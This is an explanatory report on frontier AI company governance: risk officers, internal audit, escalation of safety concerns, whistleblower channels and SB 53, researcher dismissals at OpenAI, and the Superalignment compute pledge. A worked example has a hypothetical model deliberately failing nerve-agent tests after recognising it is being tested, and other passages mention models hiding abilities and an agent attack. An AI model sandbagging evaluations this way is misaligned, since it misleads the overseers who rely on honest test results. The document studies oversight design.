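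Larkfield has hired a risk officer, Ivan, who leads the second line. He helps the first line manage its risks but also monitors and challenges it. Ivan notices that Ben's staff gave the model ten minutes for each task, although a criminal could leave it running for days. He asks for a longer test, and this time the model succeeds at nine tasks. Ben now has to improve the safeguards or persuade Ana to make an exception. Ivan reports to Ana but also briefs the board's risk committee, so the directors will hear about any exception from him.

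Julia, the internal auditor, is the third line. She reviews the last eight releases rather than testing the model, and finds that Ben announced the launch dates of five of them before Ivan saw any results. She also finds that Ivan has used the same 100 tasks for two years, so Ben's researchers have had plenty of time to train models on similar ones. She reports both findings to the board, although the first is mostly about Ben and the second is about Ivan.

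The risk officer tells the directors how dangerous the model is, and the internal auditor tells them how far they can trust the risk officer's assessment. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives much the same description of the two jobs.

### Why the auditor has two superiors

Julia couldn't report to Ivan, because she audits him. If she reported only to Ana, she could audit Ivan and Ben freely, but Ana could cancel an audit of her own decisions, such as the exceptions she has granted.

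Julia reports functionally to the board. The directors approve her audit plan, read her findings before anyone has softened them, and must agree before Ana can dismiss her. Administratively, she reports to Ana, who can quickly get her a login for Ben's servers and make his staff answer her emails. Part-time directors can't do either. Ana also has to fix most of the problems Julia finds.

Ana can still influence Julia under this arrangement, for example by being so friendly that Julia starts to avoid topics that would embarrass Ana. Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. He recommends using outside auditors as well. They have less reason to please Ana, but they know less about the company and usually see it at only one point in time.

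Ivan's position is weaker than Julia's because Ana sets his goals and pay. But he has an advantage over Farah when she reports to Ben. If Ivan and Ben disagree, their common superior is Ana, who is responsible for more than the next model.

### Where safety staff would fit

At a company like OpenAI, Schuett would make the leader of each research project responsible for its risks, and the executive in charge of research or product development ultimately responsible. He advises against splitting that ultimate responsibility between executives, because then each has less of it. The second line would be a risk team under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance staff. Lawyers can belong to either of the first two lines. David's department is in the first line if it has to make sure that Larkfield complies with the law, and in the second if it only gives advice.

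Schuett thinks AI companies should "arguably avoid" giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because these teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk. That may have been true in 2022, but evaluators who test whether a model could help somebody build a weapon already do something very similar to second-line work.

Dividing the safety staff might make more sense. Alignment researchers who change how a model behaves would stay in research, as part of the first line, while evaluators who judge whether the result is safe enough would move to the risk officer. Chen's case for integration at OpenAI is strongest for the alignment researchers, and his critics' case for independence is strongest for the evaluators, so both sides could get most of what they want. The evaluators would lose some early access, though, and the risk officer would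 need a written agreement to restore it.

Schuett gives several reasons to expect the model to reduce risk, one of which is that it closes gaps between teams. When several teams handle risk, each may assume that another is dealing with a problem. A risk officer who lists every risk and its owner can see which risks have no owner. At OpenAI, communication between agents seems to have been a risk without an owner before the Hugging Face attack, though a list would have helped only if somebody had thought to include that risk.

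Schuett puts more weight on finding safety practices that look good on paper but don't work. When he wrote his paper on internal audit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all committed in their frameworks to pause if safeguards were inadequate. (Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.) A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who decide whether the safeguards are adequate have a strong incentive to say yes. He suggests that auditors attend these people's meetings, interview them and read their documents. Auditors could also ask why the company decided not to run certain tests, which nobody can learn from the results of the tests it ran.

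An auditor can also give directors information that does not come from the chief executive and receive complaints from staff who are afraid of their managers. Schuett mentions Altman's dismissal in 2023, but adds that it is hard to say what an internal auditor would have changed.

### What experts thought in 2023, and what studies have found

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to say how far they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading developers should do. They received 51 responses. For example, 98% of respondents agreed that developers should:

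- assess risks before deploying a model
- test it for dangerous capabilities
- have third parties audit it
- restrict how people may use it
- commission red teaming, in which experts try to make it misbehave.

A company could do everything on this list under any reporting line. Outside audits are the item closest to independence, but they examine the model and not the company's management. So this near-unanimity is not evidence that the same experts would have agreed on who should manage the testers. The survey is also several years old, and 41 of the people invited did not respond.

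There is little evidence that the three lines model works. In his 2022 paper, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it helps organizations reduce risk. He suggests that experiments on company structure are hard to run, and that companies apply the model too differently to compare easily. The model failed to prevent various scandals and crises, though some of the companies involved may have applied it badly.

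The evidence on internal audit is somewhat better. One study that Schuett cites surveyed the heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared business units that had been audited with units that hadn't. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk, though an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the risk. Other studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and better prevention of fraud. Fraud is easier for auditors to deal with than a dangerous model, because they have decades of experience with it and usually know what it looks like.

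### What the rules ask for

A governance law would force Ana to reorganize Larkfield only if it required the person who checks the models to be independent, for instance by forbidding Ben to manage Farah. If the law only requires Larkfield to name someone responsible for catastrophic risk, Ana can name Ben. If it requires a description of the company's governance, Larkfield can publish the fact that Farah reports to Ben. If it requires an audit, the auditors may simply confirm that this description is correct.

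On governance, California's SB 53 relies heavily on developers describing their own practices. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

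This gives promises about reporting lines some legal force. If Larkfield promised in its framework that the risk officer would report to the chief executive, moving Ivan under Ben might be a violation. If the framework didn't specify Ivan's boss, Ana could move him without breaking any promise in it, so a cautious lawyer might advise her to promise less. Also, $1 million is a small sum to a company worth hundreds of billions.

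The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. They may also show it in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that an internal audit function would help companies fulfill their responsibility under the code for assessing systemic risk.

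Schuett goes further, writing that developers should not be able to "grade their own homework" and that governments may eventually have to require internal audit, as they do in some other industries. He cites European banking guidelines as an example.

### How developers' frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, who did the work at the organization SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Risk governance makes up a quarter of the total. It has six parts, and Anthropic's score shows how they combine:

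| Part of the governance score | Weight | Anthropic's score | Contribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% | 11.0 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 39% | 7.8 |
| Audit | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Oversight | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 63% | 6.3 |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 3.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 48.7, rounded to 49% |

Anthropic had the highest governance score, at 49%, and the median was 20%. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from across the twelve frameworks would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem may be that companies haven't adopted existing practices, many of which banks, airlines and nuclear plants worked out long ago.

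Three of the criteria correspond roughly to the second line, the third line and the board:

| Company | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

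(SaferAI, which did the scoring, had also helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework.)

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer earned it 75% on the risk officer criterion, which looks generous. Under the criterion, the officer should make sure the company manages risk properly but should not own the risk. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear whether Anthropic's officer belongs to the first line or the second. Anthropic gave the job to its chief science officer, which suggests the first. But the criterion carries so little weight that a score of zero would have lowered Anthropic's governance total only to about 46%, still the highest of the twelve.

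OpenAI has the reverse pattern, scoring 90% for its board's Safety and Security Committee and 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, but nothing for a risk officer or internal audit. On paper, it has committees above and alongside its managers but no single executive whose job is to challenge them. Microsoft did best on internal audit because its framework says the company's independent auditors cover it. The framework doesn't make clear whether those auditors examine the risks or only check that staff followed the procedure.

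Google DeepMind lost points because its framework became vaguer. An earlier version named three councils with a role in governance, but the version that Stelling and colleagues scored refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework.

A high score is weak evidence of independence. The researchers scored companies' written frameworks, not their practices, so a company with strong internal controls and a short document would score badly. They also scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. The criterion for a risk officer covers whether the officer has enough staff but not who sets the officer's pay, so Larkfield could score well on it even with Ivan reporting to Ben.

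### Paperwork and technical knowledge

Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction and that staff may find it annoying and bureaucratic. Many engineers would also object that it hands the checking to people who don't understand the models. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an auditor would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that such a delay would benefit society and perhaps the company too, since a rushed release can be expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

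The delay depends on what the auditor checks. If Ben finishes a model every six weeks and Julia takes two weeks to audit each one before launch, Larkfield spends a third of the year waiting for her. If she instead examines a sample of past releases once a year, she delays no launches. But then she may find a flaw months after customers started using the model, and critics in other industries complain that internal auditors step in too late. Larkfield still needs Ivan to look at each model before launch. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* treats audit frequency as a design question because audits have to be recent enough to matter without slowing everyone down.

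Extra checkers can also make people careless. Schuett quotes the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Suppose Ben alone would catch 80% of serious flaws. If Ivan then catches 80% of the flaws that Ben misses, they catch 96% between them. But if each relaxes because he relies on the other, and catches only half of the flaws that reach him, they catch 75% between them, which is less than Ben would catch alone.

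The complaint about technical knowledge is harder to answer. Schuett cites critics of the model who say that second-line staff are often too close to the people who make the profits and often lack the skill to challenge them. Fixing one of these problems can easily make the other worse. If Ivan's team moves to another floor, it will be less inclined to share Ben's enthusiasm for the next AI model, but it will also know less about it. The team may also have trouble hiring, because researchers skilled enough to find flaws in Ben's tests may well prefer to work for him.

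Auditors can find some failures without much technical knowledge. Before the Hugging Face attack, an auditor who knew nothing about reinforcement learning could have asked OpenAI for a list of the systems its product guardrails covered and noticed that the company's own experiments were missing. This check is more obvious in hindsight, though, and an auditor with many other things to examine might not have thought of it.

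Other failures take an expert to detect. If a model can tell when someone is testing it and deliberately does badly, the paperwork may still look perfect. Schuett admits that few people know both AI and auditing, and that nobody has yet worked out audit methods for the most advanced models. He suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves, perhaps working like Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to show how the company's own alignment strategy could fail.

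Larkfield could also lend Ivan a few of Ben's researchers for a year at a time. They would know where to look for problems, but those who expect to work for Ben again afterward would have a reason not to look too hard.

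## How a safety concern reaches someone who can act on it

Suppose Kate, an evaluator who works for Farah at Larkfield, has tested whether the new model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Larkfield's safety framework allows at most 10 successes in 50 attempts, and the model succeeded 4 times. But in 9 of the failures, it stopped just before the decisive step, after writing in its reasoning that this was probably a test. If it failed those 9 on purpose, the true number of successes is 13, which is over the limit.

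Kate wants two weeks to repeat the test with tasks that look like ordinary use. Chloe plans to launch the model in eight days.

Kate can't delay the launch, so someone has to pass her concern to a person who can, and it may change as it is passed along. Kate writes that the model may be hiding a dangerous ability. Farah has one page for twelve topics, so she writes that nine results need a second look. Ben tells Ana that the model passed and that Farah's team is doing some follow-up. Nobody has lied, but Ana no longer has a reason to ask about a delay.

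### The same doubt under four kinds of boss

Kate's concern reaches Farah first under every arrangement. Farah can order the repeat test if she has the staff, or decide that Kate is reading too much into nine transcripts and take no further action.

If Farah reports to Ana, she takes the doubt directly to the boss of everyone involved. Ana can postpone the launch and lend Farah some of Ben's computers the same day. But Ana can also ask for a note and not read it until after the launch.

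If Farah reports to Ben, Ben can settle the technical half of the problem by supplying the computers and telling his researchers to find out why the model stops. But Chloe is responsible for the launch, so Ben would have to ask Ana to delay it because of a possible fault, and since the fault would be in his own model, he has more reason than anyone to soften the message.

A safety leader who reports to a product executive like Chloe has a very short route to someone who can stop a launch, because Chloe could postpone hers without asking anybody. But Chloe also wants the launch, and if she refuses, Ana may never learn that anyone asked. The decision falls to Ana, as Chloe and Ben's common superior, only if Chloe agrees to the test and Ben won't lend the computers.

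David and Helen can't delay a launch or lend computers, so they can only take the doubt to Ana. David will ask whether the launch would break a law or the safety framework. If he thinks it might, Ana will probably listen to him sooner than to Farah, but if he thinks it wouldn't, he may drop the matter. Helen may prefer to wait until Kate is sure, to avoid warning officials about a danger that turns out not to exist.

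If Farah reports to the board, she can phone a director, and no executive can soften the message first. The director will ask Ana about it, and Ana will ask Ben, so the board will hear Ben's version too. The board may also put off the question until its next meeting, weeks after the launch.

### An illustration with invented probabilities

Suppose each manager who receives a warning passes it on with probability 0.8. The probability that the warning gets past two managers is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability that it gets past three is about 0.51.

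If a separate channel also takes the warning to the same decision-maker and works half the time, a warning that starts with three managers in the chain gets lost only if both the chain (0.49) and the channel (0.5) fail. That happens with probability 0.24, so the warning arrives with probability 0.76. The channel therefore adds about 24 percentage points to the chance of arrival when the chain has three managers, but only 10 when it has one.

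For Kate's doubt about the launch, the numbers are:

| Farah reports to | Who must pass the doubt on | Who can then delay the launch | It arrives | With a separate channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (chief executive) | Farah | Ana | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Ben (research) | Farah, Ben | Ana | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Chloe (product) | Farah | Chloe | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Helen or David (policy or legal) | Farah, then Helen or David | Ana | 0.64 | 0.82 |
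| The board | Farah | The board | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Three of the arrangements tie at 0.80, although a warning that reaches Chloe is clearly worth less than one that reaches Ana. The count covers only whether the message arrives, not what the recipient wants to do.

The calculation also assumes that each manager's decision to pass the warning on is independent of the others' decisions. That is unlikely at a real company because managers share incentives. If Ben and Chloe both earn a bonus when the model launches on time, they will tend to hold back warnings in the same weeks.

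In an extreme case, every manager passes on every warning in four weeks out of five, and none in the fifth, just before a launch. Each manager still passes on 80% of warnings overall, and a chain of three now delivers 80% of them instead of 51%. But the lost warnings are all about launches that are days away, so Kate's doesn't get through. The separate channel adds nothing if its staff feel the same pressure and also pass nothing on that week.

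Managers also have good reasons to hold some warnings back. If Larkfield's evaluators have 200 doubts a year and Ana has time for 20, somebody has to choose which ones reach her. The 0.8 should therefore apply only to warnings that deserve her attention, and nobody can measure it for a real company without knowing which warnings those were.

### Counting the managers at OpenAI

Three links in OpenAI's chain are uncertain: that Chen took over the safety teams in March 2026, that Glaese reports to him, and that he still reports to Altman. If all of these links hold, a warning from someone who works directly for the head of safety systems has to pass these managers to reach Altman:

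| Period | Managers below Altman | It arrives, at 0.8 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to March 2026 | Heidecke | 0.80 |
| March to July 2026 | Heidecke, Chen | 0.64 |
| Since July 2026 | Jain, Glaese, Chen | 0.51 |

Many evaluators also have a team leader. For example, OpenAI's specialists in biology and cybersecurity work under research leaders who report to Jain. A warning from one of these specialists has to pass four managers, so its chance of reaching someone who can act on it falls to 0.41.

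Only disputes with the product teams have to go through all three managers. A dispute with the alignment researchers has to go through only Jain to reach Glaese, and one with other researchers has to go through both Jain and Glaese. In 2025, all of these disputes went through only Heidecke to reach Altman. The extra managers therefore matter most for launches and make no difference to disputes with the alignment researchers. Glaese is also probably easier to reach than Altman was.

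Turnover among safety leaders may matter as much as the number of managers. By aidatumpoint's count, Heidecke was the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years. Someone who spent months convincing one of them of a risk may have had to start again with that leader's successor.

At OpenAI, safety-minded researchers and the commercial team once had a common superior below Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer until 2024, frequently had to settle arguments between them, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). This saved Altman's time, and Murati presumably understood the models better than a lawyer or a director would. But Altman may never have heard about the disputes she settled.

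It is hard to tell how well this worked. As an example of the tension, Meyer mentions that staff had just nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch. He doesn't say whether Murati chose nine days or whether anyone asked her for more. Chen can't play quite the same role in 2026, because the product teams are under Brockman.

Growth can also lengthen reporting chains. Meyer notes that fast-growing technology companies often hire senior people whose arrival narrows the jobs of early employees. People in Silicon Valley call this "getting layered".

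### Anthropic's channel for reporting noncompliance

A bypass channel is supposed to let employees raise a concern when the managers in their reporting chain are the problem. Anthropic has one for suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, a group that assesses whistleblowing policies at AI companies, the December 2025 version lets employees report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, but reports about the officer go to the president, Daniela Amodei. The board gets quarterly updates on the reports.

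This arrangement handles a complaint about Kaplan's own conduct reasonably well, because Amodei appears to be his boss. It handles a complaint about his department less well. Suppose Kate worked at Anthropic and thought the research staff had accepted a bad test. Her report would go to Kaplan, who is also the chief science officer and a colleague of the people she was criticizing, and it might not count as a report about him.

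Kate's doubt may not qualify, because she doesn't know that anyone has broken the policy. AIWI stresses that the channel doesn't cover other misconduct or violations of law in general. Anthropic says it handles those under separate, unpublished policies.

Anthropic released an updated procedure to staff in February 2026 and published it on March 24. The update adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally about a possible violation. That would suit Kate much better, since she could describe the nine transcripts without accusing anybody.

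### OpenAI's channel for raising concerns

OpenAI (2026) published a broader policy in January. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include gaps in testing and launch processes, and Kate's doubt would clearly qualify.

OpenAI wants employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first, and expects managers to "promptly escalate issues". But employees can go to the Compliance team at any time, or write anonymously through its Integrity Line. Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject. It can refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also end the review if it concludes that the right people are already dealing with the decision.

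OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. Compliance checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information, not whether they decide correctly. That is sensible, since compliance staff are unlikely to know more about nerve agents than Kate does. But if Ben has read all the transcripts and decided to launch anyway, compliance could find that the right person made an informed decision, which would not help Kate.

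The experts Compliance consults may also have a conflict of interest. At Larkfield, the people who know most about the test are Kate, Farah and Ben's researchers. If Kate has complained anonymously, Compliance may well ask Ben's staff whether she is right. For reports of misconduct, OpenAI promises to confirm that nobody has a conflict of interest before it assigns the case. It also aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. It makes no such commitments for safety concerns, where Compliance just notifies the employee once the review is over.

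AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had criticized the 2024 version and sent OpenAI its findings, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice.

Employees may also take concerns to regulators, the police, Congress or the California attorney general without telling OpenAI first. OpenAI lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so employees may not take concerns to just anyone outside the company. In a post about the policy, OpenAI (2026) says it distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, partly because its technology matters for national security.

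### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 makes some internal reporting compulsory. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, a large developer must let employees who handle the risk of serious incidents report anonymously if they believe in good faith that:

- the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or
- the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

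The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person.

For these reports, Compliance no longer decides what the directors hear, but they may hear it late. Larkfield could receive Kate's report today, launch the model in eight days, update her next month and tell the directors the month after, all without breaking these rules.

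The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Expert help with a nerve agent fits the definition, but nine odd transcripts may not be enough to show a "specific and substantial danger".

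The law protects Kate from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for her belief. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this test is stricter than the good-faith test for using the anonymous channel. If Kate's colleagues worked out that she had written the report, she could have no claim under this part of the law even though she had used the channel correctly.

Her doubt might be stronger as a complaint about the safety framework. If Larkfield promised there to use tests that a model can't easily recognize, launching a model without such a test could break SB 53. California's general whistleblower law then protects any employee who reports the violation to the authorities or to a person with authority over them, as LawAI explains.

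LawAI finds it unclear which employees the law protects when they report catastrophic risks. A court might decide that it covers everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. It doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

The employee's own lawsuit is probably a bigger threat to the company. The employee must show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

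### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni about a week before they published a letter on October 8, 2026, so the letter can't have caused the dismissals, although they had already raised some of its concerns. They addressed the letter to members of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

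They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also wanted clear rules for working with outside safety organizations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that a research leader at OpenAI told staff the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations.

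The three describe different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He writes that OpenAI blamed how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes he was really fired for those warnings.

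Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He thought the company was hinting that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He believes OpenAI fired all three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't act on her request to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

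OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also claimed a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter covered. They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them.

OpenAI has not publicly explained what information was involved, who received it or what the further breach was. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal but makes its account impossible to check. The researchers can describe what OpenAI told them, but they may not know everything the investigators found.

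The three different reasons don't settle whether OpenAI dismissed the three for their criticism. One investigation could have found three separate violations, but a company that wanted to remove three critics could also have gone looking for violations. The timing doesn't help much either. Korbak had earlier written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and that he was glad the company let him say so. If OpenAI dismissed him for his criticism, it must have become less tolerant of it that autumn.

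The case also shows that a bypass channel protects only some disclosures. SB 53 would have protected Korbak if he had told a manager or the attorney general about a qualifying danger. It doesn't protect conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR, and OpenAI's policy allows them only with authorization. OpenAI had clearly authorized him to discuss the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders don't know how far that permission went or whether he exceeded it.

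Talking to directors informally gives a researcher even less certainty. The three wrote that their outside contacts took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If that is true, some of the most powerful people at OpenAI knew about at least part of the work. But a director who informally encourages a researcher hasn't necessarily authorized him to share anything, and the researcher's managers can still dismiss him. It is unclear whether any of the three used the Integrity Line, or whether that would have made a difference.

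Korbak says he learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him. His account doesn't show who made the decision. But safety leaders are managers too, and a researcher may need a way to bypass the safety leader as much as a way to bypass the head of research.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar complaint in 2024. He had taken his security concerns to the board, and he says OpenAI fired him instead of giving him a warning because of a memo about security, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. His account conflicts with OpenAI's statement that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

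### David Robinson and the lack of time

David Robinson left OpenAI later that autumn, after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Asianet Newsable. In his essay for The Atlantic, he described a culture of "perpetual sprints". He wrote that he should have stayed and fought to fundamentally change how the company thought, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible, Tom's Hardware reported.

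Press accounts of the essay describe a complaint about lack of time, and don't mention a particular warning that a manager suppressed. Raising a concern properly means collecting evidence, persuading a manager and answering objections, and people who go straight from one launch to the next have little time for any of it. If Kate spends her eight days on the next model's tests, Farah won't have anything to pass on.

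OpenAI replied that it does slow down when necessary and will "pause training or hold back models", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. A pause would give evaluators the time they need, but Robinson's difficulty comes earlier, when an employee is still trying to persuade someone that a pause is necessary. Compliance could not have done much for him either, because he was concerned about the pace of the whole company, which only Altman or the board could change.

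## Who controls the safety budget and the safety leader's job

Time, which Robinson lacked, is one of four things a safety team needs from the rest of the company. The others are computing power, staff and money. At Larkfield, Ana and Erik set each department's budget for the year. After that, Ben allocates the computers and Chloe sets the launch dates, whoever Farah's boss is. The reporting line decides who controls Farah's staff, money and pay, and whom she can turn to when Ben or Chloe takes something from her:

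| Farah reports to | Who can cut her staff, money and pay | Who can stop Ben from taking her computers | Who can stop Chloe from shortening her tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (research) | Ben | Ana, if Farah goes over Ben's head | Ana |
| Chloe (product) | Chloe | Ana | Ana, if Farah goes over Chloe's head |
| Helen or David (policy or legal) | Helen or David | Ana | Ana |
| Ana (chief executive) | Ana | Ana | Ana |
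| The board | The board | Ana or the board | Ana or the board |

Moving Farah out of research therefore protects her staff, but not her computers, from Ben. It also lets her complain about him without complaining about her own boss.

### An overrun at Larkfield

Suppose Ben has 100 units of computing power for the quarter, 90 for training and 10 for Farah's team. Training then overruns by 8 units.

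| | Training | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 90 | 10 |
| Ben can move the safety share freely | 98 | 2 |
| Ana must approve the move and refuses | 90 | 10 |
| Ana must approve the move and allows half | 94 | 6 |

If Ben needs nobody's consent, he will probably take all 8 units from Farah. They cover an error of about 9% in his own plan but make up 80% of her budget. He could do this without being hostile to safety, since a half-finished training run is of little use to him and he may intend to return the units next quarter.

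With ring-fencing, Ben has to ask Ana. She may say yes, but she will at least hear which tests Farah would have to drop. If she refuses, he can shrink the training run, finish it next quarter or ask Erik for money to rent more computers.

Ring-fencing can waste computing power. If Farah's testers are waiting for a new model, her units may stand idle while Ben's researchers queue. Larkfield could let Ben borrow idle units if he returns them by a fixed date.

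Ben can also get around a ring-fence. He might give Farah the ten oldest units, or record 4 units of his own product work as safety work, which would leave her with 6 while the accounts still showed 10. If only Ana can open the ring-fence, it does not protect Farah from Ana. Some organizations go further; NASA, for example, funds its technical authority separately from the projects that authority checks.

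### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known promise of computing power for safety is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated July 5, 2023. OpenAI announced a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

OpenAI said the period was "the next four years" and the purpose was "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", but expected "many teams to contribute".

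Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, was an unusually powerful sponsor because he was also a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board. Leike was pleased with the promise and wrote that 20% of compute "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the safety work would get 20 units over four years, an average of 5 a year. If OpenAI was using 500 units a year by the end, those 5 units would be 1% of the total, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise.

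By May 2024 both leaders had left, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team who said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati, the chief technology officer, was among the executives who made the decisions.

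The team published research on whether a weaker model can control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share of OpenAI's computing power at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. It is unclear whether that is a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or of all it was using at the time.

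Leike's own statement was less specific, and the posts that Fortune quoted give no figure for his team's share of compute. When he resigned, he wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". He had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

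### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. In a public reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman thanked him for his work and said OpenAI needed to keep "elevating" its safety work. Kahn took their reply to mean that OpenAI was shifting toward testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones.

In a July 2024 letter, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor the promise and, if not, what percentage it was spending on safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). On August 1 Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (Dataconomy, 2024). In its reply to the senators, OpenAI said it had never meant the promise for one team alone.

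The original wording partly supports OpenAI, because it said many teams would contribute. But the stated purpose was to align superintelligent systems, and OpenAI had described this as an addition to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If that existing work also counted toward the 20%, OpenAI could keep the promise without devoting anything more to the problem it had announced. It does not seem to have published a breakdown of what it counted.

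### Why a powerful sponsor was not enough

Kahn's sources disagree about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, Altman returned, and Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI without formally leaving. Without him, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue successfully for its computers. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

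Neither account gives a safety leader much reason to rely on a sponsor. Even a co-founder on the board couldn't get the team what OpenAI had promised if that source is right, and if the other five are right, the team's budget depended on his standing in the company and suffered when he lost it.

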